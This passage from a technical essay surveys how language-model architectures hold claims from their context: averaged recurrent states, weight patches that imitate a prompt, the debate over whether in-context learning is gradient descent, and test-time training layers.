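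Young compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the trained state, and found that the state's direct influence had fallen to 0.03 percent by the end of the prompt. Yet in 23 of the 27 problems that the model solved only with the trained state, the new answer differed from the old one at the first character. These findings are hard to reconcile, because the probabilities at the end of the prompt determine that character. Young's explanation is that a small bias survives and tips a close choice of first character, and the rest of the program follows from it. That may be enough to change programming style, but a false date planted in the same way would have to survive until somebody asked about it, perhaps thousands of tokens later.

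### Averaging what different texts wrote

Researchers can also save the states a model produces by reading and combine them, much as others average the weights of separately trained models. In *State Soup*, Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues (2024) had Mamba-2.8B read lists of 32 worked examples, such as countries with their capitals or English words with their French translations, and saved the resulting states. States from the same task clustered together. After the model had read two examples of a task, the saved state nearest to its current state reliably came from that task.

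They then averaged states without further training. The mean of eight states, each computed from four examples, worked about as well as one state computed from all 32. In a single trial that they did not quantify, they mixed a state from counting in English with one from translating into French, and the model continued the count with "quinze", the French for fifteen.

Such mixing can be exact in a single layer. According to the splitting formula, if the layer reads text A and then text B, its state equals the state from B alone plus the state from A faded by B's decay factors. In a stack of layers this is only approximate, because what an upper layer writes about B depends on what lower layers retrieved from A. Pióro and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 news passages, each cut into three pieces of 100 tokens. Combining the states of the first two pieces with the formula gave better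 predictions of the third than a plain average did, but worse predictions than reading the pieces in order.

Averaging states from different documents is harder than averaging states from examples of one skill. *Studying the Soupability of Documents in State Space Models* (2025) finetuned Mamba-2 models to answer questions from pooled document states, and they often did as well as models that had read the documents together. Averaging the KV caches of Llama 3 8B, a transformer, worked poorly. *Weighted State Souping for Efficient Long-Context Retrieval* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) found that plain averages become noisy as the number of documents grows. Its method gives each document's state a key, compares the key with a query computed from the user's question, and uses the result to weight the average. With this method, a finetuned 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba-2 kept nearly constant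 accuracy with several times more documents than in training.

When documents are encoded separately, no document influences another's state. Leaving one out of the average therefore removes its whole contribution in every layer, without rereading the others. But the documents also can't correct each other. If the two messages about the meeting are encoded separately, their states are $(2, 0)$ and $(5, 0)$, and the plain average gives 3.5 even in a model that uses the delta rule.

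### A state written by reading and a state written by gradient descent

Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning*, compared the two ways of filling the array on the same context. Their models read tables instead of text. Each row is a labelled example, such as an airline passenger's details and whether the passenger was satisfied, and the model must predict the label of a new row. They trained a DeltaNet model (a delta-rule model without decay) with 12.5 million parameters on artificial tables of up to 1,000 rows. Its predictions got worse on tables beyond two to four times that length, even though they gave it more evidence.

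One possible explanation was that a fixed-size state cannot hold all the useful information in 128,000 rows. To test this, Schnurr and colleagues ran the whole table through the model, froze its weights and trained the resulting states by gradient descent, making repeated passes over the rows to reduce the error in the predicted labels. They held out a tenth of the rows to decide when to stop. With the optimised states, the model predicted the labels of new rows better than a softmax attention model of the same size, which keeps every row in its cache.

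They repeated this on five real tables with about 71,000 to 150,000 rows each. The states from reading averaged 0.861, softmax attention 0.879 and the optimised states 0.890, on a score where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. The largest gain was on airline satisfaction, from 0.931 to 0.993.

The array was the same size in both cases and was read by the same frozen weights, so lack of capacity cannot explain the gap. Reading had produced a worse state than the array could hold. But gradient descent made many passes, adjusted all layers jointly and reduced the error in the final answer, whereas reading makes one pass and each layer follows its own local rule. The comparison does not show how much each of these advantages contributed to the gap.

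Another of their experiments suggests that much of the trouble came from the size of the writes. The model had learned its write strengths $\beta_t$ on short tables, and on long ones it kept overwriting too strongly. Schnurr and colleagues multiplied $\beta_t$ by $256/(t+256)$, which cuts it to about a fifth of its original value at row 1,000 and to 0.2 percent at row 128,000. With this change, the model kept improving beyond its training length and got only slightly worse at the longest lengths. A single pass with a fixed formula can therefore write a much better state than the original model did, though probably not as good as the one gradient descent found.

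These results carry over to language only in part. The rows of a table can come in any order and usually reflect one underlying pattern, which a state can summarise without keeping the individual rows. A document may contain thousands of unrelated claims, and a reader may ask about any of them. Predicting labels well does not show that a state can return each of those claims, and the limits on the number of distinct keys still apply. The models were also tiny, and the longest tables were 128 times the length used in training, so the gap may be smaller for a language model working within its usual range.

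### The five questions for a recurrent state

| Question | State filled by reading | Trained starting state |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the claim? | The recurrent state and, in a hybrid, the KV cache | The same recurrent array, before the first token |
| What writes it? | A fixed formula, in one pass | Gradient descent on the model's final predictions, in many passes |
| Does one state serve every query? | Yes, until the next token changes it | Yes, every session starts from the same array |
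| How long does it last, and for whom? | One session, unless someone saves the state | Indefinitely as a file, for anyone who loads it |
| Can someone remove one claim? | By rereading the text without it | By retraining the state without it |

Query-weighted averaging is an exception to the third row. The stored document states stay the same, but the program computes a new starting state for each question, so the questions don't all use the same array.

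A company could store Young's trained states in a 48-megabyte file for years and load them for every customer, but within each session, most of their direct effect soon fades as the model processes the prompt. A slow weight matrix acts the same way on the last token of a session as on the first. If a trained starting state did make a model act on a claim with nothing about it in the context, the belief would come from training, as a parametric belief does, but a long enough conversation could gradually erase it.

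How to remove a claim from the array also depends on how it got there. In a single Mamba-2 layer, someone can subtract a token's write, as under the additive rule, after scaling it by the decay since it was written. A trained starting state has no separate writes to subtract, because each gradient step adjusts the whole array to fit the training examples. One claim's share is therefore no easier to isolate there than in the slow weights.

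## Transformers: a prompt rewritten as a change of weights

Unlike linear attention and state-space layers, an ordinary transformer does not rewrite any weights while it reads a prompt. But Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that for any prompt and almost any later token, a small change to the weights would make the model produce the same output with the prompt deleted. If the model stored that change, a claim in the prompt would also be in the weights, and the usual distinction between context and weights would not hold for the most common kind of language model.

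### The patch and its proof

In each layer, attention passes a vector to the MLP. Call this vector $a$ when the model processes a token without the context, and $a + d$ when it processes the same token with the context, so that $d$ is the shift the context causes. The MLP first multiplies the vector by a matrix $W$ (the $W_1$ of the earlier formula), and the rest of the MLP works only from the result. To imitate the context, we therefore need a change $\Delta W$, or patch, for which $(W + \Delta W)\,a = W(a + d)$. Dherin and colleagues use this one:

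$$\Delta W = \frac{(W d)\, a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

The proof takes two lines:

$$\Delta W\, a = W d\, \frac{a^\top a}{\lVert a \rVert^2} = W d$$

$$(W + \Delta W)\, a = W a + W d = W (a + d)$$

The only condition is that $a$ is not zero. The patch has rank one, meaning it is the outer product of two vectors, like each write in linear attention. It equals a delta-rule write with $a$ as the key, $W(a+d)$ as the new value and $1/\lVert a \rVert^2$ as the strength.

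Many other matrices satisfy the equation. Dherin and colleagues chose the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries. It leaves the output of $W$ unchanged for every vector perpendicular to $a$.

A real layer needs a second correction, because the attention output is also added directly to the running vector, bypassing the MLP. In the original transformer design, the MLP ends by adding a fixed vector called a bias, and adding $d$ to that bias provides this correction. Once the first layer's output is right, the second layer receives the right input, and the same argument applies to every later layer. Dherin and colleagues checked this numerically on a ten-layer transformer, and the two ways of computing each layer's output agreed to about one part in a million.

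Many current models have no such bias. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) extended the proof to them, starting with Gemma, Google's family of open models. A Gemma MLP multiplies its input by two matrices, so the patch changes both. The MLP ends by multiplying each output number by a trained scale, and the patch changes those scales to supply the missing $d$. More generally, an exact patch exists if changes to the weights can reproduce the effect of any change in the MLP's input and can add any desired vector to its output. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and mixture-of-experts models all qualify. A layer that normalises its output to a fixed length and has no trainable scale afterwards would not, because $d$ can be longer than anything the MLP could add, but Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real model built that way.

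They tested the method on Gemma 3 1B by prompting it for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. For each new token, they ran the original model on the prompt and everything generated so far, and recorded every layer's output. They then computed patches that reproduced those outputs and ran the patched model without any of the earlier text. With 32-bit arithmetic, both versions gave the highest probability to the same next token at every step. With the less precise 16-bit format that models commonly use, agreement fell to 87.5 percent, because computing the new scales involves dividing by numbers close to zero. A more stable version of the patch restored agreement to 100 percent. The method also worked on Falcon 7B, and on Gemma 3 4B with an image in the prompt.

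These results confirm that the algebra holds in a real language model despite rounding errors. They don't show that the patched weights store the prompt, because the researchers computed every patch from a run that included the whole prompt. If they had deleted the prompt after the first token, they could not have computed the patch for the second.

### One context and three queries

A small example shows why the patch has to change. Suppose that $W$ is a single row, $(1, 1)$, so that the output is the sum of the vector's two numbers. One context stays in place while the model handles three different queries. (A query here is whatever token the model is processing, and $a$ is the vector it would have without the context.)

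| Query | Vector without the context | Vector with the context | Correct output | Exact patch | Output with fixed weights $(3, 2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 2)$ | 3 | $(2, 0)$ | 3 |
| 2 | $(0, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ | 2 | $(0, 1)$ | 2 |
| 3 | $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ | 2 | $(0, 0)$ | 5 |

For the first query, the shift $d$ is $(0, 2)$ and $W d$ is 2, so the patch is $2 \times (1, 0) = (2, 0)$. The patched weights $(3, 1)$ turn $(1, 0)$ into 3, the same output the original weights give for $(1, 2)$. For the second query, the patch is $(0, 1)$. Adding both patches to $W$ gives $(3, 2)$, which works for both queries because their vectors are perpendicular.

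The context has no effect on the third query, which might be a question about an unrelated subject. The correct output is still 2, but the weights $(3, 2)$ give 5. No other fixed weights would work, because the first query requires the first weight to be 3 and the second query requires the second weight to be 2.

A single patch could work for every query only if $W d$ were a linear function of $a$. In the example, the context's effect on $(1, 1)$ would then be the sum of its effects on $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which is 3, and the answer of 5 would be correct. With softmax attention, $W d$ isn't generally linear in $a$. A sentence that calls London the capital of Poland may shift the vector a lot in a question about Poland and hardly at all in a question about soup, however the two vectors are related.

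### Replacing many patches with one

Fixed weights can still come close. Dherin and colleagues compute the exact patches for a set of calibration queries and then look for the one matrix $M$ that best imitates them all. They call it a thought patch. It minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert M a_i - W d_i \rVert^2.$$

*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) gives the solution to this kind of least-squares problem:

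$$M = \Big(\sum_{i} (W d_i)\, a_i^\top\Big) \Big(\sum_{i} a_i a_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

It is unique only if the second sum has an inverse, which requires calibration vectors that span the whole space. For the three queries above, $M$ is $(1, 0)$ and the patched weights are $(2, 1)$. These give 2, 1 and 3 instead of 3, 2 and 2, so every output is off by one. Calibrating on only the first two queries gives patched weights of $(3, 2)$, which are correct on those two but off by three on the third.

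Dherin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where each prompt lists example inputs and outputs and the model must predict the output for a new input. They fitted thought patches to between 1 and 100 calibration queries and tested them on 100 others. Patches fitted to only a few queries did well on those but poorly on new ones. With more calibration queries, this gap narrowed, and the patched model's outputs approached those of the model with the full prompt.

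This is encouraging but far from a test of belief. Like the tables in Schnurr and colleagues' experiments, a regression prompt follows one rule, and a single matrix may capture one rule far better than a document full of unrelated claims. If the calibration set has no question about a meeting, losing the time of the meeting would have little effect on the fit. Goldwaser and colleagues say the method in *Transmuting prompts into weights* successfully absorbs complex prompts for longer generated text, though three of them also worked on that paper.

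### Exact conversion when attention is linear

If the attention is linear, the dependence on the query is easy to separate out. The shift is then $d = (\sum_i v_i k_i^\top)\, q$, where the sum runs over the tokens of the prompt, and the exact patch becomes

$$\Delta W = W \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big) \frac{q\, a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

Only the last factor changes with the query. The sum in brackets is the fast-weight matrix of linear attention, so the layer can store it and apply it to each new query.

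In *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) replaced a prompt with a change of weights by adding a new matrix of parameters to each attention layer and setting it to the sum that the prompt had produced. They showed that changing the layer's existing key and value matrices is not enough, because those matrices multiply the input and so contribute nothing when it is zero, whereas the deleted prompt would still have contributed something. They point out that their change is equivalent to starting a recurrent model from a different state. Layers that average their values need a second stored sum, and the common method of encoding word positions requires rotating the stored keys to account for the missing tokens.

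In one test, a 12-layer linear transformer read random sequences of letters. Within each sequence, certain letters always had the same successor, which the model could learn only from the text. It predicted these successors with 99.95 percent accuracy with the prompt, 2.23 percent without it, and 99.95 percent when the converted matrices replaced the prompt.

Chen and colleagues then tried the conversion on GPT-2, an older language model with softmax attention, and used randomly chosen features to approximate the exponential. Removing the prompt changed the model's scores for possible next tokens by 16.56 percent. The conversion reduced this difference to 9.17 percent, so more than half of it remained. In one example, the prompt stated that Bill Gates was born in Seattle. Given only "He is the CEO of", the converted model continued with Microsoft, while the original continued with a cryptocurrency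 exchange.

Chen and colleagues' proof that exact conversion is impossible covers only the existing matrices of a linear attention layer, but Dherin and colleagues cite it as proof for standard architectures. Chen and colleagues list exact conversion for softmax attention as a question for future research. However, a fixed-size sum of key-value products cannot achieve it for prompts of arbitrary length, because no finite set of features reproduces the exponential in softmax.

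### Is learning from a prompt gradient descent?

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, such as translating a new word after seeing ten translated pairs. The effect of a prompt can be written as a change of weights, which suggests, but does not prove, that the model trains itself while it reads. Several researchers proposed similar ideas before Dherin and colleagues, though they meant different things by this kind of training.

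Von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that a transformer can carry out gradient descent on a small model inside itself. Their construction uses linear attention and examples $(x_i, y_i)$ from a linear rule. Suppose the internal model starts with weights $\omega_0$ and takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ on half the squared error over all the examples. Its prediction for a new input $x$ is then

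$$\omega_0 x + \eta \sum_i (y_i - \omega_0 x_i)\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

This is the dual form of a linear layer, with the inputs as keys and the errors as values, so a linear attention layer with suitable weights can compute it in one pass. For example, if a prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, the starting weight is 0 and the step size is 0.2, then the gradient step changes the weight to $0.2 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 2$, which predicts 6 for the input 3. Attention computes the same prediction as $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 6$, without forming the weight.

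Dai and colleagues made a stronger claim the same year, about what trained language models actually do rather than what a transformer could do on a simple problem. They argued that ordinary language models learn from a prompt much as they would from being finetuned on the examples in it.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that evidence for the first claim does little to support the second. The supporting experiments trained transformers specifically on the kind of problem they would later see in the prompt, while language models learn from ordinary text. The constructed weights are also unrealistic. In a model of LLaMA-7B's size, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse.

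Shen and colleagues then gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples in the prompt and compared its predictions with those it made after finetuning on the same examples. The predictions differed noticeably, and on most datasets learning from the prompt was more accurate. Finetuning on eight news articles labelled by topic gave 42 percent accuracy, and reaching 69 percent took 512 examples. The researchers could not search every subset of the weights for a hidden internal model, so they tested only a few plausible candidates.

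Shen and colleagues also pointed out that the order of the examples affects a language model's answers, whereas gradient descent on all the examples at once ignores the order. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, replied that this difference disappears if gradient descent takes the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues had done. That answers the theoretical objection but only part of the empirical one, because Shen and colleagues had also measured two variants of gradient descent that can depend on order, and learning from the prompt was still considerably more sensitive to order than either variant.

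Dai and colleagues had measured to what extent examples in the prompt move a model's attention outputs in the same direction as finetuning does. Deutch and colleagues challenged this evidence by repeating the comparison on a network with random weights, which cannot learn from a prompt. On a corrected version of the measure, where 1 is a perfect match, the trained model scored between 0.04 and 0.17 on five datasets and the untrained one between 0.04 and 0.18. Because the two models scored about the same, the trained model's scores are no evidence that it learns by gradient descent. On a second measure, which compares changes in the attention scores, the trained model did better on three of the five datasets, so this result is less clear than Deutch and colleagues' summary suggests.

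Deutch and colleagues also identified a difference in how information travels during finetuning and in-context learning. In ordinary finetuning, the change to a layer depends on errors passed back from the layers above it, whereas when a model reads a prompt, each layer receives information only from the layers below. A modified gradient descent with the same restriction matched in-context learning better, raising the average score from 0.10 to 0.17 on the first measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the second. Both scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out unrelated causes for the improvement.

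The implicit patch gives no new support to the stronger claim. Dherin and colleagues add the tokens of a prompt one at a time, compute the patch after each, and show that the resulting sequence of weights has the form of gradient descent. They also explain that this follows from the algebra alone. For any change $G$ and step size $h$, one can define the loss $L(W) = -\operatorname{trace}(G^\top W)/h$, and a gradient step on that loss changes the weights by exactly $G$. Even a random sequence of changes can be written this way. One must already know the change to write down the loss, so the loss does not explain why the change happens. Goldwaser and colleagues present the same kind of loss as evidence that their patches are more than "algebraic rearrangements", but it can't show this because such a loss exists for any change.

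Dherin and colleagues have better evidence from an experiment. They took a transformer trained on linear regression and compared its implicit patches with explicit finetuning on the same examples. The two reduced the error at similar rates and changed the weights in similar directions. However, the transformer had been trained on the same task as the one in the prompt, the set-up that Shen and colleagues had criticised. The experiment supports the claim that transformers can learn to behave like gradient descent on such problems.

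Some later work also makes the weaker claim. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify examples in a prompt by kernel gradient descent. In that method, each example corrects the prediction for a new input in proportion to the prediction error on that example and the example's similarity to the new input. This would again be gradient descent on a simple function of the examples, and the language model's own weights would not change.

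The patch theorem gives no reason to prefer either side. It holds even for a network with random weights, or when a recurrent network or state-space layer replaces attention, so it can't explain why trained transformers are good at learning from prompts. Dherin and colleagues call the weight changes implicit because they are never computed when the model runs. Goldwaser and colleagues warn that an equivalent weight change doesn't show that the model executes a learning algorithm.

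### The five questions for a prompt in a transformer

The model writes the claim to the KV cache during its ordinary pass over the text. The exact weight patch correctly describes the claim's effect on one token, but the model doesn't store this patch. A researcher has to compute it from the attention outputs with and without the context.

The cached entries for a prompt stay the same for every later query, whereas the exact patch to the weights changes with each query and so lasts for a single token. One might expect the opposite from the words "context" and "weights". A thought patch works for every query, but only approximately. The matrices that Chen and colleagues add work exactly for every query, provided that the attention is linear.

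A claim in the cache lasts as long as someone keeps the cache, usually for one session. A thought patch or a converted matrix could be kept in a file indefinitely, and anyone with the file could load it, much like a trained adapter. A claim stored this way, like one in a saved linear-attention matrix, would fit the definition of neither an in-context belief nor a parametric one.

The patch formula also works for part of a context, so one can compute the effect of a single sentence on a given token. This requires the vectors with and without that sentence, and anyone who has the text to compute them could just as well delete the sentence and process the rest again. Subtracting an entire thought patch restores the original weights exactly, but removing one claim from it is harder. Softmax attention coefficients sum to one across tokens, so each sentence affects how much the others contribute,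 and the fitted patch has no separate term for any of them. The practical way to remove the claim is to fit a new patch to the text without it.

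## Test-time training layers: learning or attention?

A test-time training (TTT) layer changes its own weights as part of its normal operation and keeps the change for the tokens that follow, whereas a researcher has to wait until the model has run to work out a weight patch that imitates a prompt. The layer's recurrent state is a small neural network, which the layer trains on the text as the model reads it. Most researchers describe the trained network as a memory that the text fills. A group led from NVIDIA disputed this in 2026, arguing that such layers are a form of linear attention and do not store and retrieve anything.

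### A state that is itself a network

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, built a layer that computes a key, a value and a query from each token, as attention does. In place of a cache it holds a network $f_W$ with weights $W$. For each token the layer takes one gradient step and then reads:

$$\ell_t(W) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f_W(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1}), \qquad o_t = f_{W_t}(q_t)$$

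The step makes the network's output for the key more like the value, and the layer then passes the query through the updated network. If the network is a single matrix, so that $f_W(k) = Wk$, this step is exactly the delta rule. Sun and colleagues contributed a framework in which the state can be any network. They tested TTT-Linear, which uses one matrix, and TTT-MLP, which uses two layers.

The outer loop trains the matrices that produce keys, values and queries, the formula for the step size $\eta_t$, and the starting weights $W_0$, which are the same for every text. It differentiates through the inner steps, so the slow weights learn to define training tasks for the small network that help the whole model predict the next word. The inner loop updates only $W$, which Sun and colleagues describe as "merely a hidden state, not a parameter" from the outer loop's perspective.

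Taking the steps in order is slow because each gradient depends on the weights left by the previous token. Sun and colleagues therefore compute the gradients for 16 tokens at a time, all from the same weights, and this changes what the layer stores. Suppose the message giving the meeting time as two and the message moving it to five fall in the same group, both with the key $(1, 0)$, and an empty linear memory uses a step size of 1. Both gradients are computed from the empty memory, so the layer writes $2 + 5 = 7$, the same mistake the additive rule makes. Sun and colleagues prove more generally that a linear network that starts at zero and computes every gradient from its starting weights gives the same output as linear attention. In a model of 125 million parameters, replacing one group of 2,048 tokens with groups of 16 lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest gain from any single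 change they made.

In models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, both versions kept improving their predictions as the context grew to 32,000 tokens, whereas Mamba stopped improving after about 16,000.

### Titans, LaCT and MesaNet

*Titans* (2025) adds momentum and forgetting to the inner loop. In simplified form,

$$M_t = \mu_t M_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1}), \qquad W_t = (1 - \alpha_t)\, W_{t-1} + M_t.$$

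The paper treats the gradient as a measure of surprise, since a token the network already predicts well changes the weights little. The momentum term $M_t$ makes a surprising token keep changing the weights for some time after the model has read it. The factor $1 - \alpha_t$ shrinks old content, so a claim can fade here as it does in a state-space layer. The paper appeared without code, and *Titans Revisited* (2025) tried to rebuild the model but found several design choices too loosely specified to reproduce the results easily.

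LaCT, short for large-chunk test-time training, comes from *Test-Time Training Done Right* (2025). It updates the network once per chunk of text, which makes much better use of graphics hardware. Chunks of a few thousand tokens are common in language models, and *tttLRM* (2026), which applies the method to 3D scenes, gives an upper limit of a million. LaCT usually uses the objective $-f_W(k)\cdot v$, which also underlies the additive rule. It handles nearby text with ordinary attention over a sliding window, and it depends heavily on this window. In *ParaTTT* (2026), Loo, Tumma and colleagues trained a 340-million-parameter LaCT without the window. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 463, against 26.6 for Gated DeltaNet, and it retrieved none of the facts hidden in long texts.

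*MesaNet* (2025) replaces the gradient step with the best possible answer at each token. For a linear memory this is a least-squares problem with a known solution,

$$W_t = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \le t} k_i k_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1},$$

where $\lambda$ penalises large weights. Both sums have a fixed size, so a layer can carry them forward like any other state. In the earlier example of overlapping keys, with 2 stored under $(1, 0)$ and 5 under $(0.6, 0.8)$, the delta rule damaged the first value and returned 4.28. With a negligible $\lambda$, the least-squares matrix is $(2, 4.75)$, which returns both values correctly. But it handles the corrected meeting badly. Two messages under the same key give 3.5, the average that minimises the total error, unless older tokens count for less. On one group of four language benchmarks, MesaNet averaged 40.6, DeltaNet 40.2,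 Gated DeltaNet 40.8 and a transformer 42.2, so solving the inner problem optimally made little difference there.

### The case against memory

In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) reasoned that if these layers store values under keys and retrieve them, performance should rise and fall with the quality of storage and depend on the query. They tested a LaCT language model with 760 million parameters, a LaCT model that draws a scene from new camera angles, and ViTTT, an image classifier.

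In one test, they increased the number of inner gradient steps in trained models. The inner loss fell, as expected, but the language model and the scene model got steadily worse. In another, they replaced gradient descent with gradient ascent, so that every step increased the inner loss, and retrained each model from scratch. They also fed the key into the network in place of the query.

| Version | Text, perplexity (lower is better) | New camera angles, image quality in decibels (higher is better) | Image classification, accuracy |
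|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Finally, they plotted the scene model's keys and queries, which occupied clearly different regions. The network therefore trains on one kind of input, the keys, and is then applied to another, the queries.

To explain these results, they proved that a wide class of TTT layers can be rewritten as a sum over past tokens. Suppose the inner network ends in a matrix $W$ with no bias, and let $\phi_t$ stand for all its earlier layers as they are after token $t$, so that $f(x) = W\phi_t(x)$. Gradient descent changes the last matrix by an outer product each time. Adding up the changes gives

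$$o_t = W_0\, \phi_t(q_t) + \sum_{i \le t} g_i \,\big(\phi_{i-1}(k_i) \cdot \phi_t(q_t)\big).$$

Here $g_i$ is the error signal at the network's output for token $i$, scaled by the step size. The features $\phi_{i-1}(k_i)$ act as keys, $\phi_t(q_t)$ as the query and $g_i$ as the values. Momentum only changes how much each $g_i$ contributes.

This explains the ascent result. With LaCT's objective, $g_i$ is $\eta_i v_i$, and ascent turns it into $-\eta_i v_i$. The outer loop can cancel the minus sign by learning values of the opposite sign. In Liu and colleagues' interpretation, the theorem also fits the other results, because extra steps give the model a different attention operation from the one it was trained with, and keys and queries need not be similar if both are inputs to learned features.

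### How far the tests reach

The ascent test turns out to be weak evidence against memory. Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, proved that for objectives like LaCT's, every model that uses ascent has a counterpart that uses descent and gives identical outputs. The counterpart's last inner matrix has the opposite sign throughout, as does the slow matrix that reads the memory's output. In the meeting example, the ascent model stores $-2$ for a meeting at two, and whatever reads the memory flips the sign back. A table with every entry negated holds as much information as the original. One would therefore expect similar scores from retrained models whether or not the layer is a memory. (In ViTTT the reversal was also incomplete, since Hu found that one of its two inner components went on descending.)

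With the squared error of the original TTT layers, each gradient ascent step enlarges the existing error, so ascent is not a mirror image of descent. Hu trained a small eight-class classifier with such a memory, using either descent or ascent. Averaged over three runs, accuracy was 79.5 percent with descent and 70.4 percent with ascent. The outer loop could only partly compensate for a bad inner rule.

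The inner loss is also a poor measure of storage in LaCT because, like the additive rule's objective, it has no minimum. Taking two steps on the first meeting message would store 4 instead of 2, which lowers the loss but makes the answer wrong. LaCT limits this effect by rescaling its weights after each update, but the slow weights have still learned to work with a single step. Liu and colleagues themselves blame this mismatch between the number of steps in training and in use, and it would disrupt a real memory just as much.

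Using the key as the query would make the memory useless if each token mostly retrieved its own value. But *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes tokens in LaCT's language version as reading the weights left by earlier chunks, where the tokens' own values are not yet stored. At a second mention of the meeting, the layer could still retrieve what it stored at the first if the two mentions produce similar keys. The mismatch between keys and queries is a more serious objection for a nonlinear inner network, which may behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. In a linear memory, only the product of key and query matters, and it can be informative even when keys and queries form two well-separated groups.

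Another problem is that LaCT's perplexity may hardly depend on its fast weights. *Modular TTT* (2026) compared LaCT models with and without the TTT branch, using an attention window of 512 tokens. At 930 million parameters, the loss was 2.4009 with the branch and 2.4012 without it. At 160 million, the model without the branch did slightly better. If the same holds in Liu and colleagues' configuration, which may differ, changing the branch will have little effect on perplexity. By contrast, the perplexity of TTT-Linear, which has no attention, depends heavily on its fast weights. Hu ran two released models on *War and Peace* with their fast weights frozen, and perplexity rose from 12.8 to 54.2 in one and from 11.3 to 50.6 in the other.

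A model can also lose much of its recall with almost no change in perplexity. Loo and colleagues trained 340-million-parameter models with a two-layer memory, and in one version they replaced the delta rule in the hidden layer with an additive rule. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 25.5 to 25.6, but accuracy at finding a fact hidden in 4,000 tokens fell from 32.6 to 7.2 percent. Liu and colleagues report no retrieval test of this kind.

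Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, did run a retrieval test. Their layer stores information in a table of 262,144 slots, using gradient descent on a squared error to update only a few slots for each token. They hid five codes, each with a six-digit number, in a text of 4,000 tokens and asked for one of the numbers. In models with little or no other long-range attention, accuracy was often below 10 percent after one reading. A second reading, with its second round of updates, raised it above 50 percent in many cases, and further readings raised it above 70. More inner training therefore improved retrieval in this test. The result shows that a memory updated by gradient descent can store and return particular facts, but the design differs too much from LaCT to show that LaCT does so.

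None of these replies refutes the theorem, which is correct for the last layer of the network. But the theorem is another use of the dual form of a linear layer, and the same rewriting works for the last layer of any network trained by gradient descent, so it can't show that a layer isn't learning or storing information. Calling the layer linear attention doesn't show this either, since linear attention is itself a memory.

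The features in the theorem's sum also change as the model reads. In the smallest possible case, $f(x) = w\,(u x)$ with $w = u = 1$, suppose the network reads the key 1 with the value 2, using squared error and a step size of 0.5. Both weights become 1.5, and the output for the query 1 rises from 1 to 2.25. The sum splits this into 1.5 from the starting matrix and 0.75 from the token. But without the token the output would have been 1, so 0.5 of the token's effect is counted in the starting matrix's term. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that once the earlier layers change too, the output is no longer a simple weighted sum over history. LaCT's optimiser also reshapes each chunk's combined update, whereas the paper's derivation reshapes each token's update separately, and the results are not equal in general.

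Their theorem covers only key-value objectives and a linear last layer without a bias, so it excludes layers that learn to predict the next token while reading. Within that scope, they simplified LaCT in stages. The complete model had a perplexity of 16.43. Updating only the last inner matrix gave the best result, 15.93, while full reduction to linear attention gave 16.80, worse than both. Loo and colleagues' results favour the more complex memory. Their two-layer version beat Gated DeltaNet on perplexity at both 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and at the smaller size it scored 41.9 against 32.5 percent on SWDE, a test of recalling details from a document. They trained each configuration only once and didn't match the models for computation, so how much the changing features contribute remains open.

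### Two names for one computation

Liu and colleagues describe learning as attention, while others do the reverse. Sun and colleagues prove that softmax attention is a TTT layer if the inner learner keeps its training examples and predicts by averaging the most similar ones. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026), which appeared after Liu and colleagues' paper, still presents linear attention, DeltaNet and softmax attention as three ways of fitting a function to the keys and values in the context.

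Suppose a model with TTT layers reads that the meeting has moved to five and later plans the afternoon around that time. By the definitions used here, this is an in-context belief, as it would be with linear attention, because the claim is in the present context. Saying that the layer "learns" makes it sound like a parametric belief, since gradient descent has put the claim into the weights of a network, while saying that the layer "attends" makes it sound like an in-context one. Both descriptions follow from the same equations, and the model behaves the same under either, so the kind of belief doesn't depend on which description we choose.

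It is still unclear how readily such a layer replaces an old claim with a new one. In the smaller of Hu's two TTT-Linear models, the median strength of a write ranged from 0.1 to 4 percent across layers. Under the plain delta rule, this would be the share of an old value that one write replaces, so a single message moving the meeting would barely change the stored value. But the released models normalise their outputs before computing the error, so the figure doesn't directly measure how fast a layer revises what it stores. Hu also did not test the models on a text in which a fact changes.

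### The five questions for a TTT layer

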